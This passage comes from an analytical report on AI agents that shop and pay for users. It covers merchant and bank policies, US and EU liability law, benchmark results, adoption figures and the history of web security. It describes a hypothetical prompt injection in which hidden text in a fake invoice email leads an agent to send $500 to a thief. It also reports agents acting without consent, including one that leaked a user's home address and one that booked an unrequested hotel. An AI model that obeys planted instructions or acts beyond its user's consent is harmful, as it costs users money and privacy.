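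Amazon's own Buy for Me feature, which shops on other companies' sites, follows the rule Amazon wants others to follow. It identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. The rule also suits Amazon well, because small brands often can't afford to opt out the way a store of its size can.

If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, as the August ruling implies, the user may also be the one who breaks Amazon's conditions, and Amazon could close the account. The banks' new terms similarly treat whatever an agent does as the customer's own act. This reasoning protects Perplexity from a hacking claim, but at Wells Fargo it makes the customer liable for the cost.

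### Sites that let agents in

Kohl's, Yelp, Delta and United have also shut agents out. Other companies admit agents through connections that the companies control. Muse can connect directly to Gmail, Ticketmaster and Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. Walmart lets Muse check out, with optional spending caps. Target treats agents' purchases as authorised by the customer, according to Michelle (2026) in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*.

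The most complete example comes from finance. In May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood launched accounts for trading by agents. These accounts keep the agent's money separate from the rest of the customer's money, let the customer set hard spending limits, and include a button that shuts the agent off. If a customer puts $300 in such an account and keeps $20,000 outside it, the agent can't lose the $20,000, even if a hostile web page manipulates it. These protections limit the customer's losses, but Robinhood's terms still make the customer accept "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent".

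### A deceived agent sends $500

Suppose a customer gives her agent the login to her American checking account and asks it to pay her bills. An email that looks like a plumber's invoice contains hidden instructions, and the agent sends $500 to a thief. Whether she gets the money back depends mainly on the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it. They cover most electronic payments from personal accounts, including debit card purchases and transfers through a bank's website.

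The Act protects customers against "unauthorized" transfers. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. An important exception here is that a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer "furnished" the access device to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. An access device is any card, code or other means of getting into the account, so a username and password qualify.

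The exception doesn't apply when someone gets the access device through fraud or robbery. If a customer reads her password to a caller posing as her bank, she hasn't furnished it in the legal sense, and any transfers the caller then makes are unauthorised.

Small changes to the facts lead to different answers.

- **The thief steals the login.** He hacks the company that runs the agent, copies the password and sends himself $500. The CFPB gives almost this example, in which a customer shares her login with a third party and a hacker takes it from that party's computers. The transfer is unauthorised, and the bank has to deal with it.
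- **The agent makes a mistake.** It misreads a real invoice and pays the wrong plumber. The customer handed over the login and nobody committed fraud, so the exception for furnished access probably applies and she bears the loss, at least as far as the bank is concerned.
- **She has already told the bank to cut the agent off.** If the agent then sends $500, the exception no longer applies and the transfer is unauthorised.
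- **The thief deceives the agent.** He never has the password. The agent does, because she gave it to the agent, and it uses the password to send him the money.

The last case is the hard one. Her best argument is that the thief initiated the transfer by taking control of her software without her authority. She could also argue that planting text that makes a third party's computers use a password isn't so different from breaking into those computers to steal it. She would add that she authorised the agent to pay her bills, and the transfer wasn't one of them.

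The bank would reply that the thief never obtained the access device, so he didn't obtain it through fraud. The exception concerns transfers by someone the customer gave access to, and it exists largely for transfers that go beyond what she meant to allow. If she had lent her card to a nephew and a swindler had talked him into sending $500, she would have the same difficulty. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, takes this position in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), which warns that customers may be liable for their agents' mistakes.

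The word "person" is another problem, because an agent isn't a legal person. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool, in which case she initiated the transfer herself and it wasn't unauthorised. It could instead decide that the company running the agent initiated the transfer, since the company is a legal person and held her login. Or it could decide that the thief initiated it, which is the only one of these answers that clearly helps her.

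The bank probably has the slightly better argument on the present wording. But *New Reg E Liability* (2026), from Dickinson Bradshaw, a law firm that advises banks, warns that banks may end up bearing the losses from agents' errors, and points out that Regulation E also covers "incorrect" transfers. That would help the customer only if a transfer can be incorrect even when the bank carried out the instruction exactly as received, which seems a strained reading. Lawyers expect the question to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

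If the transfer is unauthorised, the most she can lose depends on how quickly she reports the problem, under limits set out in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. For a single $500 transfer with a stolen login, she would normally lose at most $50. If she waits more than two business days after learning of the theft, she can lose up to $500 in total if there are further transfers. There is no limit on transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the problem, until she reports it. If she is found to have furnished the login, she would therefore lose about $450 more in this case, and far more if the agent had access to her savings.

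Someone in her position also has an incentive to hide the agent's role. The bank's records show an ordinary login and may not show that an agent made the payment, so telling the bank the truth gives it its best defence.

### Whether a bank's terms can override the law

JPMorgan's and Wells Fargo's terms treat whatever a customer's agent does as authorised. These terms can't shift a loss that the law puts on the bank, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars any agreement that waives a customer's rights under it, and the CFPB says that a contract that tries to waive them violates the Act. The terms also change little when the law already puts the loss on the customer, as it probably does when an agent makes an honest mistake.

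TechRadar reported that Citi's terms leave customers fully at fault even if someone hacks their agent. That can't be legally correct when a thief steals the login from the agent's developer, whatever the terms contain. Regulation E also prevents banks from using a customer's carelessness to increase her liability. Someone who writes her PIN on her debit card keeps her protection, so someone who breaks the bank's rule against sharing passwords probably shouldn't lose it for that reason alone.

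The terms could still matter as evidence, because a customer who has read that an agent's payments count as her own will find it harder to argue that she gave the agent less authority. They also matter more for business accounts, because the Act covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Telling customers that they are responsible will also deter many from asking for their money back, including some who have a right to it.

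All of this could change. The CFPB's answers on what counts as unauthorised date from 2021, before people were giving language models their bank logins, and the bureau could revise them. According to The Paypers, regilators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. A signed mandate would help show what a customer had allowed, but it doesn't settle who should pay when an agent stays within its limits and sends money to a thief.

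### Credit cards and European payments

Credit cards are usually a safer way to pay through an agent. The law caps the customer's liability for an unauthorised charge at $50 no matter when she reports it, and the card networks have voluntarily reduced that to zero, for debit cards too. If the agent had paid the fake plumber $500 by credit card, she could also dispute the charge because nobody did the work, regardless of who authorised the payment. During the dispute, the bank's money would be at stake, not the balance she needs for rent.

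Cards don't remove the problem of authority, though. A credit card charge isn't unauthorised if the person who made it had *apparent* authority, meaning that the cardholder's conduct made that person appear to have authority. Giving an agent a card number and telling it to shop looks a lot like such conduct. Cards still give better protection, mainly because of the right to dispute a purchase and the networks' own rules.

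This gives people a reason to be careful about what their agents pay with. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may send payments through new systems, such as stablecoins (digital tokens that track the value of a currency), that may lack the same protections. A user whose agent saves $3 in fees this way could lose the whole $500 if the seller is a fraud.

The European Union has a similar rule with a different exception. Under its second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she agreed with the bank, and her loss from a stolen card or login is normally limited to €50. But she bears the whole loss if she was grossly negligent. A European bank could argue that giving an agent a password is grossly negligent, whereas Regulation E doesn't allow that argument in the United States.

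The directive also requires European banks to let licensed companies start payments for customers who consent, a right Americans lack. The customer usually has to approve each payment with a strong check such as a fingerprint. An agent's developer could get a licence or work through a company that has one. The agent could then prepare a payment for its user to approve without ever holding her password, but it couldn't pay bills while she slept.

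### Whether refusal stops agents or steers them

So far, banks seem to be steering agents toward approved forms of access rather than shutting them out entirely. Schwab intends to let agents read balances and research through the Model Context Protocol, with its own permissions to stop them from moving money. Citi and JPMorgan allow read-only access through open-banking companies, and PNC bans agents except those it specifically permits. The National Law Review advises banks to include an exception in their agreements for any connection they later offer, which suggests it doesn't expect them to keep agents out permanently.

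Read-only access would have prevented the $500 transfer completely, whether or not the model resisted the hidden text. It wouldn't prevent an agent from reading the customer's balance and then leaking it into a form on a hostile page. It also falls well short of the agentic Web that Yang and colleagues describe, because users would still have to do tedious tasks like paying the electricity bill themselves.

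Refusing agents is even less likely to stop them altogether in shopping. An agent can pay by card without logging in to the customer's bank, and a store that blocks Muse loses orders to stores that don't. TechCentral.ie suggests that Amazon's block will hardly affect its sales because so few people shop through agents. The effect will grow if Muse and its competitors keep growing. Stores also have trouble enforcing a block against an agent that doesn't identify itself, and one federal appeals court made the anti-hacking law a weaker threat in August. They can still use technical measures, close accounts and sue for breach of contract.

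Approved connections seem the most likely outcome for both banks and large stores before 2029, because they let the bank or store see which agent is calling, limit what it does and cut it off, and they give the developer access that won't suddenly disappear. Extending these connections from reading data to making payments would be much easier with agreement on who covers the losses when an agent is deceived, but no American regulator has yet settled that. Ward expects the rules to come after "a new set of accidents".

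Requiring approval may favor large companies, however. Dimon told analysts that there could be thousands of rogue agents, and a bank that wants to vet agents one by one will start with those of Meta, OpenAI and Google. A small developer, or a user who runs an open-source agent at home, may never be approved, even if that agent is better protected than Muse. If most banks and large stores work this way, agents could act for people across much of the Web, but only a handful of companies could supply them.

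## How well agents do everyday tasks and how much people use them

Even if hotels admit agents and banks honour their payments, agents will be of little use if they book the wrong rooms or hardly anyone uses them. AI models still fail a large share of shopping tasks even when nobody is attacking them, and agents completed well under 1% of online purchases in the autumn of 2026. But sales through agents have grown very fast since September, so the low share could mean that people don't want agents to buy for them, or only that most people haven't tried it yet.

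### Visa's shopping test

In autumn 2026 Visa tested 22 AI models from 12 labs on 15 shopping tasks, which included buying a TV, a laptop and a personal care appliance. Each model attempted each task three times, for 990 runs. The customers don't state much of what they want. One customer who needs a TV mentions that a relative recommended a brand and that they have a membership with a supplier. The model has to ask questions to learn the customer's budget, which video formats the TV must support, and that it needs to work for gaming. If no product fits, the model should buy nothing. A model fails if it picks a suitable TV without learning enough to justify the choice, because Visa didn't want to reward lucky guesses.

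The models passed 57.2% of the runs overall, ranging from 28.9% for the worst model to 82.2% for the best. Many of the failures seem to come from asking too few questions, since the five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% of their runs and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that many agents misunderstood what customers preferred or didn't know what to ask, which led to many wrong purchases.

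A failed run does the customer little harm if the model buys nothing, but 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, ended in a purchase. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck, but the customer would have to return the others or keep a TV that doesn't do what they wanted.

The models were also inconsistent, passing all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time. That is more than the roughly 19% expected if each attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of success, so a given model handles some tasks fairly dependably. But models often failed on tasks they had already passed, which makes it difficult for users to learn from experience when to trust an agent. The five models that cost the most per run passed 67.1% of runs and the five cheapest passed 50.2%, which is a problem for free agents that have to run on cheap models.

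The test probably makes agents look worse than they would on the Chicago hotel errand, where the user states the city, length of stay and price limit at the start. Visa chose customers who don't know what they want. Many people shop that way, but they can decide what they want before delegating to an agent. Visa invites the public to take the test but reports no score for people, so it's unclear how many of these failures a human shop assistant would have avoided.

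The test is too easy in other respects. It doesn't yet cover checkout, payment or placing the order, so no model had to deal with a crashed page, a bot blocker or a fee that appears at the last step. Wahba calls the 22 entrants personal agents, but Visa tested models, not finished products, so Muse could do better or worse than the model it runs on.

Visa earns money when agents buy things with its cards, so it has little reason to invent failures. It also benefits from showing that agents are promising but unreliable, because it sells Intelligent Commerce products, which its announcement presents as a way to build the trust that agents lack. The figures still seem credible, because Visa described the scoring rules and lets anyone replay the attempts.

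### Mistakes in ordinary use

The public mostly learns about agent accidents outside the laboratory through anecdotes. KPBS's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) mentions users who reported that their agents had acted without their consent. One user's agent reportedly sent the user's home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace, and another's booked a hotel. Neither story involves a hostile web page, and neither shows how often such accidents happen.

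The mistaken hotel booking is easier to fix because many hotels allow cancellation, whereas nobody can take back an address that a stranger has read. Requiring the agent to ask before sending any message might have prevented that leak.

Emily Pfeiffer, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told KPBS that shoppers should imagine they are instructing a young child who will probably misinterpret them. This is sensible advice, but it means shoppers must do some of the work they hoped to avoid.

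Agents' ordinary mistakes could easily cost users more than attacks do. Suppose someone makes 50 purchases a year through an agent that gets 5% of them wrong, and notices four out of five mistakes before approving the purchase. That leaves one bad purchase every two years on average. In the earlier invented example of attacks, where 1% of hostile pages succeed, a user's agent would be hijacked about once in 137 years. If a bad purchase costs $20 in postage and annoyance and a hijacking costs $500, mistakes cost the user $10 a year and attacks less than $4.

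Hijackings would do more harm than an agent's ordinary mistakes if hostile pages became much more common, or if a hijacking emptied a savings account. Ordinary mistakes are also easier to live with because they happen at a steady rate and shops usually accept returns. But a developer with excellent defences against prompt injection could still lose customers over wrong sizes and missed deliveries.

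### Agents' share of Black Friday

The long weekend after Thanksgiving is the busiest period of the year for American online shops, and 2026 was the first year in which personal agents could pay for orders during it. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded about $20 million in agents' orders through its Link wallet between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. In the same period of 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds.

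Americans spent $48.6 billion online between Thanksgiving and Cyber Monday, according to Adobe data in etailment's *US-Cyber-Week* (2026). Without Thanksgiving, which Stripe's figure leaves out, the total is $41.5 billion, so agents using Link accounted for about five cents of every $100 spent. That share is slightly too high because Adobe counts spending at retailers, whereas about 40% of agents' spending through Link on Black Friday went elsewhere, according to figures in *KI-Agenten gehen einkaufen* (2026).

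The main weakness of this comparison is that Link handles only some of the purchases that agents make. According to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026), Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, described Link's purchases as a portion of the agent transactions that Stripe sees. But even if Link handled only a tenth of agents' purchases that weekend, the total would be $200 million, or about 0.5% of online spending.

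Other estimates are similar. The Dutch payment company Adyen estimates that agents make less than 0.5% of transactions, and the consultancy Bain estimates that they made 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide, worth 0.2% of the total value. The fraud-prevention company Accertify found that agents had placed orders at 55% of the retailers it studied but made well under 1% of the purchases, according to COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*.

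Bain and Forter disagree about the size of agents' orders. Bain's estimates imply that an agent's typical purchase is worth about half as much as the average one. On Forter's network, the average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for an order that a person placed directly. The two companies cover different shops and probably different countries, and agents in other markets may make many small purchases. Treating any of these shares as more precise than the nearest half a percentage point would be unwise.

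In Forter's data, most agent orders already fall within limits that cautious users might set. Over the 90 days to 29 November, 72% were under $200, the highest spending cap Walmart offers, and only 4% were over $1,000.

### How fast agents' purchases are growing

Forter reported 197 times as many agent orders over the five days from Thanksgiving as in the 2025 season. The multiple is so large mostly because few agents could buy anything in 2025. If agents had placed one in 100,000 orders then, they would now place about one in 600. COINTURK reported a multiple of 115 for the same holiday up to Sunday, before Forter had counted Cyber Monday. A figure that changes so much in a day is a poor basis for predictions. Forter also sells retailers tools for dealing with agents, so it benefits when retailers think agents are arriving quickly.

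Stripe's figures cover a shorter period but are easier to compare with online spending overall. Agents' spending through Link was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the Friday before, the number of purchases was 71% higher, and a third of the buyers were making their first purchase through an agent. But between the same two Fridays, all online spending in the United States rose about 245%, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion, according to Adobe data cited by COINTURK. The analyst Eric Seufert argued that the rise in agents' spending was weak for such a busy day.

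Much of the weakness comes from what agents were buying. According to Inc. Russia (2026), goods made up only about a third of agents' spending through Link in a typical November week, but about 60% on Black Friday. If the share on the previous Friday was also a third, agents' spending on goods rose about 3.5-fold in a week, almost exactly as fast as everyone else's. This rough calculation suggests that the holiday made people neither more nor less likely to use agents for shopping.

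Shopify reported that its merchants received 6.6 times as many orders from AI channels over the weekend as a year earlier, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026). That figure could include people who clicked a link in a chatbot and then paid, so it may not measure purchases by agents. Shopify did not give the number of orders.

Another Shopify figure has probably been misreported as a Black Friday result. *KI-Agenten gehen einkaufen* reports that sales through agents on Black Friday were 3.3 times those of the year before. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* traces the number to an earnings call on 3 November, more than three weeks before Black Friday.

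### Why Salesforce counts a fifth of sales

Salesforce predicted that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of a forecast $357 billion in worldwide online spending during the holiday week, or about 21%. It later reported that AI had influenced 23% of Thanksgiving Day orders, according to Sostav's *Шопинг-агенты тратят на покупки больше людей*. These figures are about fifty times Bain's estimate for agents, but Salesforce and Bain could both be correct because they measured different things.

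Forter defines an agent order as one that the agent itself placed, and an AI-influenced sale as any purchase in which AI played some part. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about running shoes and then buys a pair themselves has made an AI-influenced purchase. Stripe's and Forter's figures for agent-completed purchases include only those in which the software completed the checkout.

News reports often miss this distinction. Digiday wrote that AI agents "drove" $67 billion in sales during the 2025 holiday week, about 20% of orders. Muse didn't exist then, and OpenAI's Instant Checkout had been open for only about two months, so agents can't have made nearly that many purchases. Salesforce sells AI assistants to retailers, so it benefits from using the broader measure.

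Adobe's measure is narrower than Salesforce's because it counts only clicks on links, according to CBS News' *Cyber Monday was the biggest online shopping day of all time* (2026), so the visitors are people. Visits to American retail sites from AI tools rose 91% in a year, and those visitors were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors. The higher purchase rate doesn't show that the AI persuaded anyone, since people who have already discussed a product with a chatbot are probably closer to a decision. These visits are still less than 1% of retailers' traffic, according to a Bain analysis that Wahba cites.

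AI advice is now a common part of shopping, but purchases by agents remain rare. Andrew Lipsman, an independent analyst, said in Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) that most consumers use AI to find products and track deals, then click "buy" themselves. The software doesn't handle payment in these cases, so figures for AI-influenced sales don't show that people accept the risks of letting agents pay.

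### Errands other than shopping

People may want agents for travel more than for any other errand. In the November week that Inc. Russia describes, flights, hotels and other travel services accounted for more than 40% of agents' spending through Link, well ahead of goods. More than half of the people who bought something through an agent on Link later did so again, usually in the same category. Agents' travel orders on Forter's network averaged $509.

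The hotel booking is thus close to a typical use of an agent that can make payments. Comparing hotels is tedious, and rooms cost enough to make a search worthwhile. This also means agents are most popular where mistakes cost more than usual. A non-refundable room booked for the wrong weekend may cost several hundred dollars, whereas a shopper can return the wrong shampoo.

Only about 500 of Uber's roughly 320 million trips and orders in the last week of October came through agents, or about one in 640,000. Ordering a car takes a few taps and the app already knows where the user is, so an agent saves very little effort.

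Agents made 68.3 million payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, according to Allium, a company that tracks blockchain payments. The payments totaled $3.7 million, or about five cents each. Most were presumably software paying other software for data or computing, which x402 was designed for. The count is a poor measure of demand from ordinary people, because one program can make a million payments, including to itself.

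No comparable data seem to exist for errands that involve no payment, such as answering email or making appointments. Companies report how many people use an agent, but rarely how many tasks it finished correctly. This gap is serious because these errands may be most of what people do with agents, and often require access to the user's inbox.

### What people say about letting an agent pay

Surveys consistently find that most people are reluctant to let an agent pay, but the share who are willing ranges from 6% to about a third. Companies with something to sell commissioned all of these surveys. The Harris Poll questioned American consumers for Visa (2026) from 26 to 28 May, more than three months before Muse launched. Klaviyo, which published *AI Agents Boost Holiday Shopping Revenue* (2026), sells marketing software, as does Zeta, whose survey iProUP cites. Accertify, like Okta, sells security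 products. Riverty and Adyen, which both process payments, report a representative German survey of people up to age 65 in *Wenn KI einkaufen geht*.

| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Letting an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first | 31% likely, 67% unlikely; 41% wouldn't do it at all |
| Zeta | Letting AI buy gifts without reviewing them | 9% would |
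| Visa | Trusting generative AI to handle payments for them | 23% do |
| Klaviyo | Using an agent to complete a purchase | 6% comfortable |
| Accertify | Giving an agent their card details | 73% not ready to |
| Riverty and Adyen | How much an agent could spend by itself each month | 50% up to €50, another 24% up to €100, another 15% up to €250 |

The answers differ largely because the surveys worded their questions differently and polled different people. Klaviyo's question seems milder than Okta's, since it doesn't mention skipping the review, yet far fewer people said yes. The German question was about how much an agent may spend, which invites people to name a sum, and "up to €50" may include some who would allow almost nothing. A difference between one company's survey and another's from the previous year is therefore poor evidence of a trend.

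In Visa's survey, trust rose from 23% to 61% when the question named Visa as the company securing the payment. This suggests that many people worry more about who stands behind the transaction than about the AI itself. But a question from Visa about trust in Visa is hardly neutral, and respondents risk nothing by saying they trust a familiar brand. Muse's users already have protections from Link, but not many of them have used the checkout yet.

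People act more cautiously than many of their survey answers suggest. Accertify found that 8% of consumers had ever let an agent buy something for them. The German survey found that 93% wanted to be able to see or stop an AI's purchasing decisions at any time, and almost half wanted a person to confirm every purchase. Stripe already requires Link users to approve the amount of each purchase, according to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026).

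### Why so few people buy through agents

Landymore quotes Tedeschi calling agents' purchases "a three-month-old technology", and their newness must explain some of the low use. Agents' weekly spending through Link grew nearly a hundredfold after the start of September. Stripe's agent wallet works only in the United States, and OpenAI's wallet launched two weeks before Black Friday. New payment habits usually take years to spread, so three months of data can't show how common agents' purchases will become.

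But time doesn't explain why people who already have an agent rarely buy with it. Muse had more than 10 million active users in November, according to ENTER.CO. If orders through Link were about as large as the ones Forter sees, $20 million is roughly 92,000 orders. Even if each came from a different Muse user, fewer than 1% of Muse's users would have bought anything through Link on the biggest shopping weekend of the year.

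Fear about security is the reason people give most often in surveys. In Visa's *74% of Asia Pacific Consumers Already Use AI to Shop* (2026), a YouGov survey of 14,764 people in 14 markets, concerns about security and transparency made people hesitate at checkout. The reluctance that Okta and Zeta measured explains less than it seems to, because both asked about purchases that nobody reviews, and someone who refuses those can still use an agent that asks before buying. The worry about handing over card details that Accertify found would deter people from using either kind of agent.

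The size of agents' orders gives a small reason to doubt that fear alone keeps people from using agents. Nervous users would probably start with cheap purchases, but agents' orders for physical goods averaged $249 on Forter's network, far more than people spend when they order directly. However, these figures cover only people who chose to use agents, so they can't show why others didn't.

Bad results probably play some part. OpenAI retired its error-prone Instant Checkout in March 2026, according to AP's *Visa Plugs Its Payment Network Into ChatGPT*. Merchants had also been slow to adopt it because it charged them 4% of each sale. The best evidence that poor results aren't the main obstacle today is that more than half of Link's agent users came back for another purchase. If four in ten purchases went wrong, as Visa's test might suggest, fewer people would presumably return. But early users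 tolerate more trouble than most people would.

Lack of need fits the pattern of use better than any other explanation. Travel is overrepresented, and Uber orders are nearly absent. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director quoted by Landymore, said that AI agents can solve shopping, "but it's not really a problem to be solved", because many people enjoy it. Choosing a gift is part of the point of giving one, which may be why so few people would let AI buy gifts unseen. According to Inc. Russia, more than half of the shoppers surveyed by the research company Kantar preferred to make the final decision themselves. If this explanation is right, better security would make existing users safer but wouldn't bring in many more, at least for shopping that people enjoy.

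Use is also low partly because some shops block agents. Amazon is the largest online store in the United States, and Muse can't buy from it, even for customers who trust the agent. Users who run into a few such blocks may well give up, so low use is a poor measure of what people want.

Two changes could help separate these explanations. Digiday reports that Amazon is considering letting Muse back in. If agents' orders jumped once it did, access would have been a large part of the problem. Stripe lists a future option that would let Link users set a budget instead of approving each purchase. If few people turned it on, the obstacle would be a wish to keep control. Wide use would mean agents were making purchases that nobody checked, which would give attackers much more reason to target them.

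## Whether security can catch up after deployment

Few people let agents spend their money, so companies still have some time to improve security before losses grow large. Supporters of an agentic Web argue that the Web itself developed this way, since people shopped online for years through flawed browsers and badly protected shops before defences improved. The history partly supports them, but online shopping grew slowly, and American law had limited how much shoppers could lose to card theft long before any online shop opened.

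### How online shopping became safe enough

Mosaic (1993) and Netscape Navigator (1994), the browsers that first brought the Web to ordinary people, had no same-origin policy. They hardly needed one, because web pages couldn't yet run code. Netscape introduced JavaScript in 1995 and the policy soon after. Developers of agentic browsers have been slower. Atlas and Comet came out in 2025, and in 2026 researchers were still proposing ways to apply an equivalent rule to agents.

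Encryption took longer to get right. Netscape released SSL, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, in 1995. That September, two graduate students at Berkeley showed that Netscape's browser generated its secret keys so predictably that an attacker could guess them. Netscape fixed the mistake and replaced SSL's flawed design in 1996. But SSL protected card numbers only on their way to the shop, and many shops then stored them carelessly. The card networks didn't agree on common security rules for shops, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, until December 2004.

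Shoppers could put up with this because credit-card holders' liability had been capped at $50 since 1970. So the precedent had poor engineering but good liability rules already in place. Users whose agents pay by credit card get much of that protection, but users whose agents log in to bank accounts may not.

Online shopping was also small while its defences were weak. President Clinton's *Statement on the First Estimate of E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2000) gave the first official figure, $5.3 billion for the last quarter of 1999. That was 0.6% of American retail sales, according to FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), which republishes Census Bureau data. The share was 1.5% three years later, 2.2% when the card networks issued their rules, 5.1% at the end of 2011 and 10% at the start of 2019. The pandemic then raised it from 11.9% to 16.3% in a single quarter,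 and it was 16.9% in early 2026. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) puts it at nearly 18% for the third quarter, but the Census Bureau has revised its series, so the last two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Online shopping's share of retail grew 2.5-fold in the first three years of official figures. If agents' share of online purchases, now below half a percent, grew at the same rate, it would be only about 1% in 2029, and banks and shops could learn from small losses. But agents could spread much faster, because they can use existing internet connections and websites. Online shopping could grow only as people got connected and shops built sites.

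### How banks came to defend their customers' devices

Since 2005, banks have repeatedly taken on the job of protecting their customers' devices. That year, American bank regulators issued guidance that pushed banks toward stronger logins. Some banks began to show each customer a familiar picture, so that customers could recognize a fake site when the picture was missing. Researchers demonstrated a way around the picture within a year, and studies found that customers ignored its absence.

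From about 2008, malicious programs such as Zeus operated inside the victim's logged-in banking session, so their activity looked to the bank like the customer's own, much as a hijacked agent's would. American courts asked whether a bank's security for business accounts was commercially reasonable, and banks whose security was not bore the loss. Banks responded by recognising customers' devices and confirming payments through a separate channel.

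Malware moved to phones in the 2010s, so banks hardened their apps and began to analyse how customers type. From 2019, European rules required banks to tie each approval to a particular payee and amount. Germany's chipTAN system already did this with a separate reader that displays the payment before the customer confirms it. In 2024 the United Kingdom began requiring banks to reimburse customers who had been tricked into sending money to swindlers.

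Online banking is the best precedent for supporters of an agentic web, because banks worked around malware without eliminating it. They assumed an attacker might control the customer's computer and moved the important check outside it. The "trusted surface" in Google's AP2 applies the same idea to agents.

Two parts of the history are less encouraging. Each round took three to seven years, so a similar effort that began now would finish between 2029 and 2033. Banks also acted largely because regulators and courts made them pay for failures. Several American banks are now trying to make customers pay for agents' mistakes, which weakens the banks' reason to invest in protecting agents.

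### The agents promised in 2001

An earlier plan for agents on the Web failed for reasons other than security. *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) describes a woman called Lucy whose mother needs a series of physical therapy sessions. Lucy instructs her agent through a handheld browser, and it retrieves the details of the prescribed treatment. In *Software Agents (image)*, an outline of one of the article's illustrations, the agent then negotiates with a service that finds providers, agrees on payment for its help, and tentatively reserves an appointment. Apart from the subject, this is almost the same task as the hotel errand.

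Software in 2001 couldn't understand an ordinary web page, so the Semantic Web required site owners to label their content in shared vocabularies that machines could process. A clinic, for example, would label one piece of text as a free appointment and another as a price. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov et al., 2025) attributes the plan's failure mainly to incentives. Labels were expensive to write and maintain, and no business model repaid the sites that did it. The reasoning software also couldn't handle a Web full of errors and contradictions, and the agents were too limited to do anything that justified the effort.

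In 1996 the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents began a parallel effort to standardise messages between agents, but it did no better on the open Web. Its standards were complex and fitted badly with the Web's simple requests and replies. Even agents that followed the standards needed separate agreements before they could work together.

In 2006, Berners-Lee and colleagues described their idea, the Semantic Web, as largely unrealised. Academic papers on it peaked as a share of computer science publications two years later. The large number of papers on agents today is therefore weak evidence that an agentic Web is near.

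Language models remove the Semantic Web's main obstacle, because an agent can now read a page written for people without the owner having to label anything. Most agents' orders can therefore already go through ordinary store pages, and the Semantic Web's failure is a poor reason to doubt that agents will spread.

There is reason to doubt that defences will spread along with agents. Signed requests, mandates and narrow permissions all need work from websites and banks, but much of the benefit goes to others. A small hotel that adds mandate checks does the work, while the guest, the card company and the agent's developer get most of the protection.

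Sites adopt standards that benefit them. Petrova and colleagues note that by 2016 more than 31% of web pages carried labels from Schema.org, a simpler vocabulary. Search engines use those labels to display results, which gives sites a reason to add them. Card networks can create a stronger incentive. In October 2015 they made American shops that couldn't read chip cards responsible for much of the counterfeit fraud that chips would have prevented. A similar rule could favour shops that check what an agent's user authorised, but until one exists, most shops have little reason to add such checks quickly.

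### What is different about agents

A developer can fix a browser bug by sending every user a corrected version, but nobody knows how to make a model reliably ignore a stranger's instructions. Losses may still fall without a complete fix, as card fraud has relative to spending, even though cards also have a flaw that nobody has removed. *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), from the card-industry trade publication Nilson Report, puts losses at 6.43 cents per $100 in 2024, down from 6.58 cents the year before. However, a bank can check a payment's payee and amount from outside, while an email or web form has no equally simple summary, so it will be harder for software outside the model to tell a theft from an ordinary message.

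Attackers also have AI now, which they didn't when online shopping began. Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) cites Google's security firm Mandiant as finding that in 2025 attackers exploited software flaws an average of seven days before a patch existed. Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud* (2026), which summarises a Visa report, describes scams as one of the fastest-growing consumer risks, driven partly by AI impersonation.

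Defenders also use AI, and in card payments they seem to be winning. By Visa's count, fraud involving tokens, the substitutes for real card numbers, fell 9.6% in the second half of 2025 from a year earlier. Losses from enumeration, in which criminals try many card details to find ones that work, fell 16%. David Robertson, publisher of the Nilson Report, credits AI with the best fraud-detection models the industry has ever had. But Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) warns that as these controls improve, criminals move to "people, processes, and third-party integrations". An agent connected to a customer's accounts is such an integration, and criminals can persuade it almost as they would a person, so better card security may send more attackers toward agents.

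An agent can also hold much more of its user's authority at once than a shopping website ever did. A shopper in 1999 who chose a bad site exposed a card number, while a hostile page that takes over an agent may gain access to the user's inbox, bank and medical records. Unmitigated Risk's *Agents, Not Browsers*, a blog post on the likely timetable for agents, calls this danger "multiplicative" because a failure in one service can give the attacker a way into others. One counterargument is that people already live with this risk in email, since a thief who controls someone's email account can reset the passwords to most of their other accounts.

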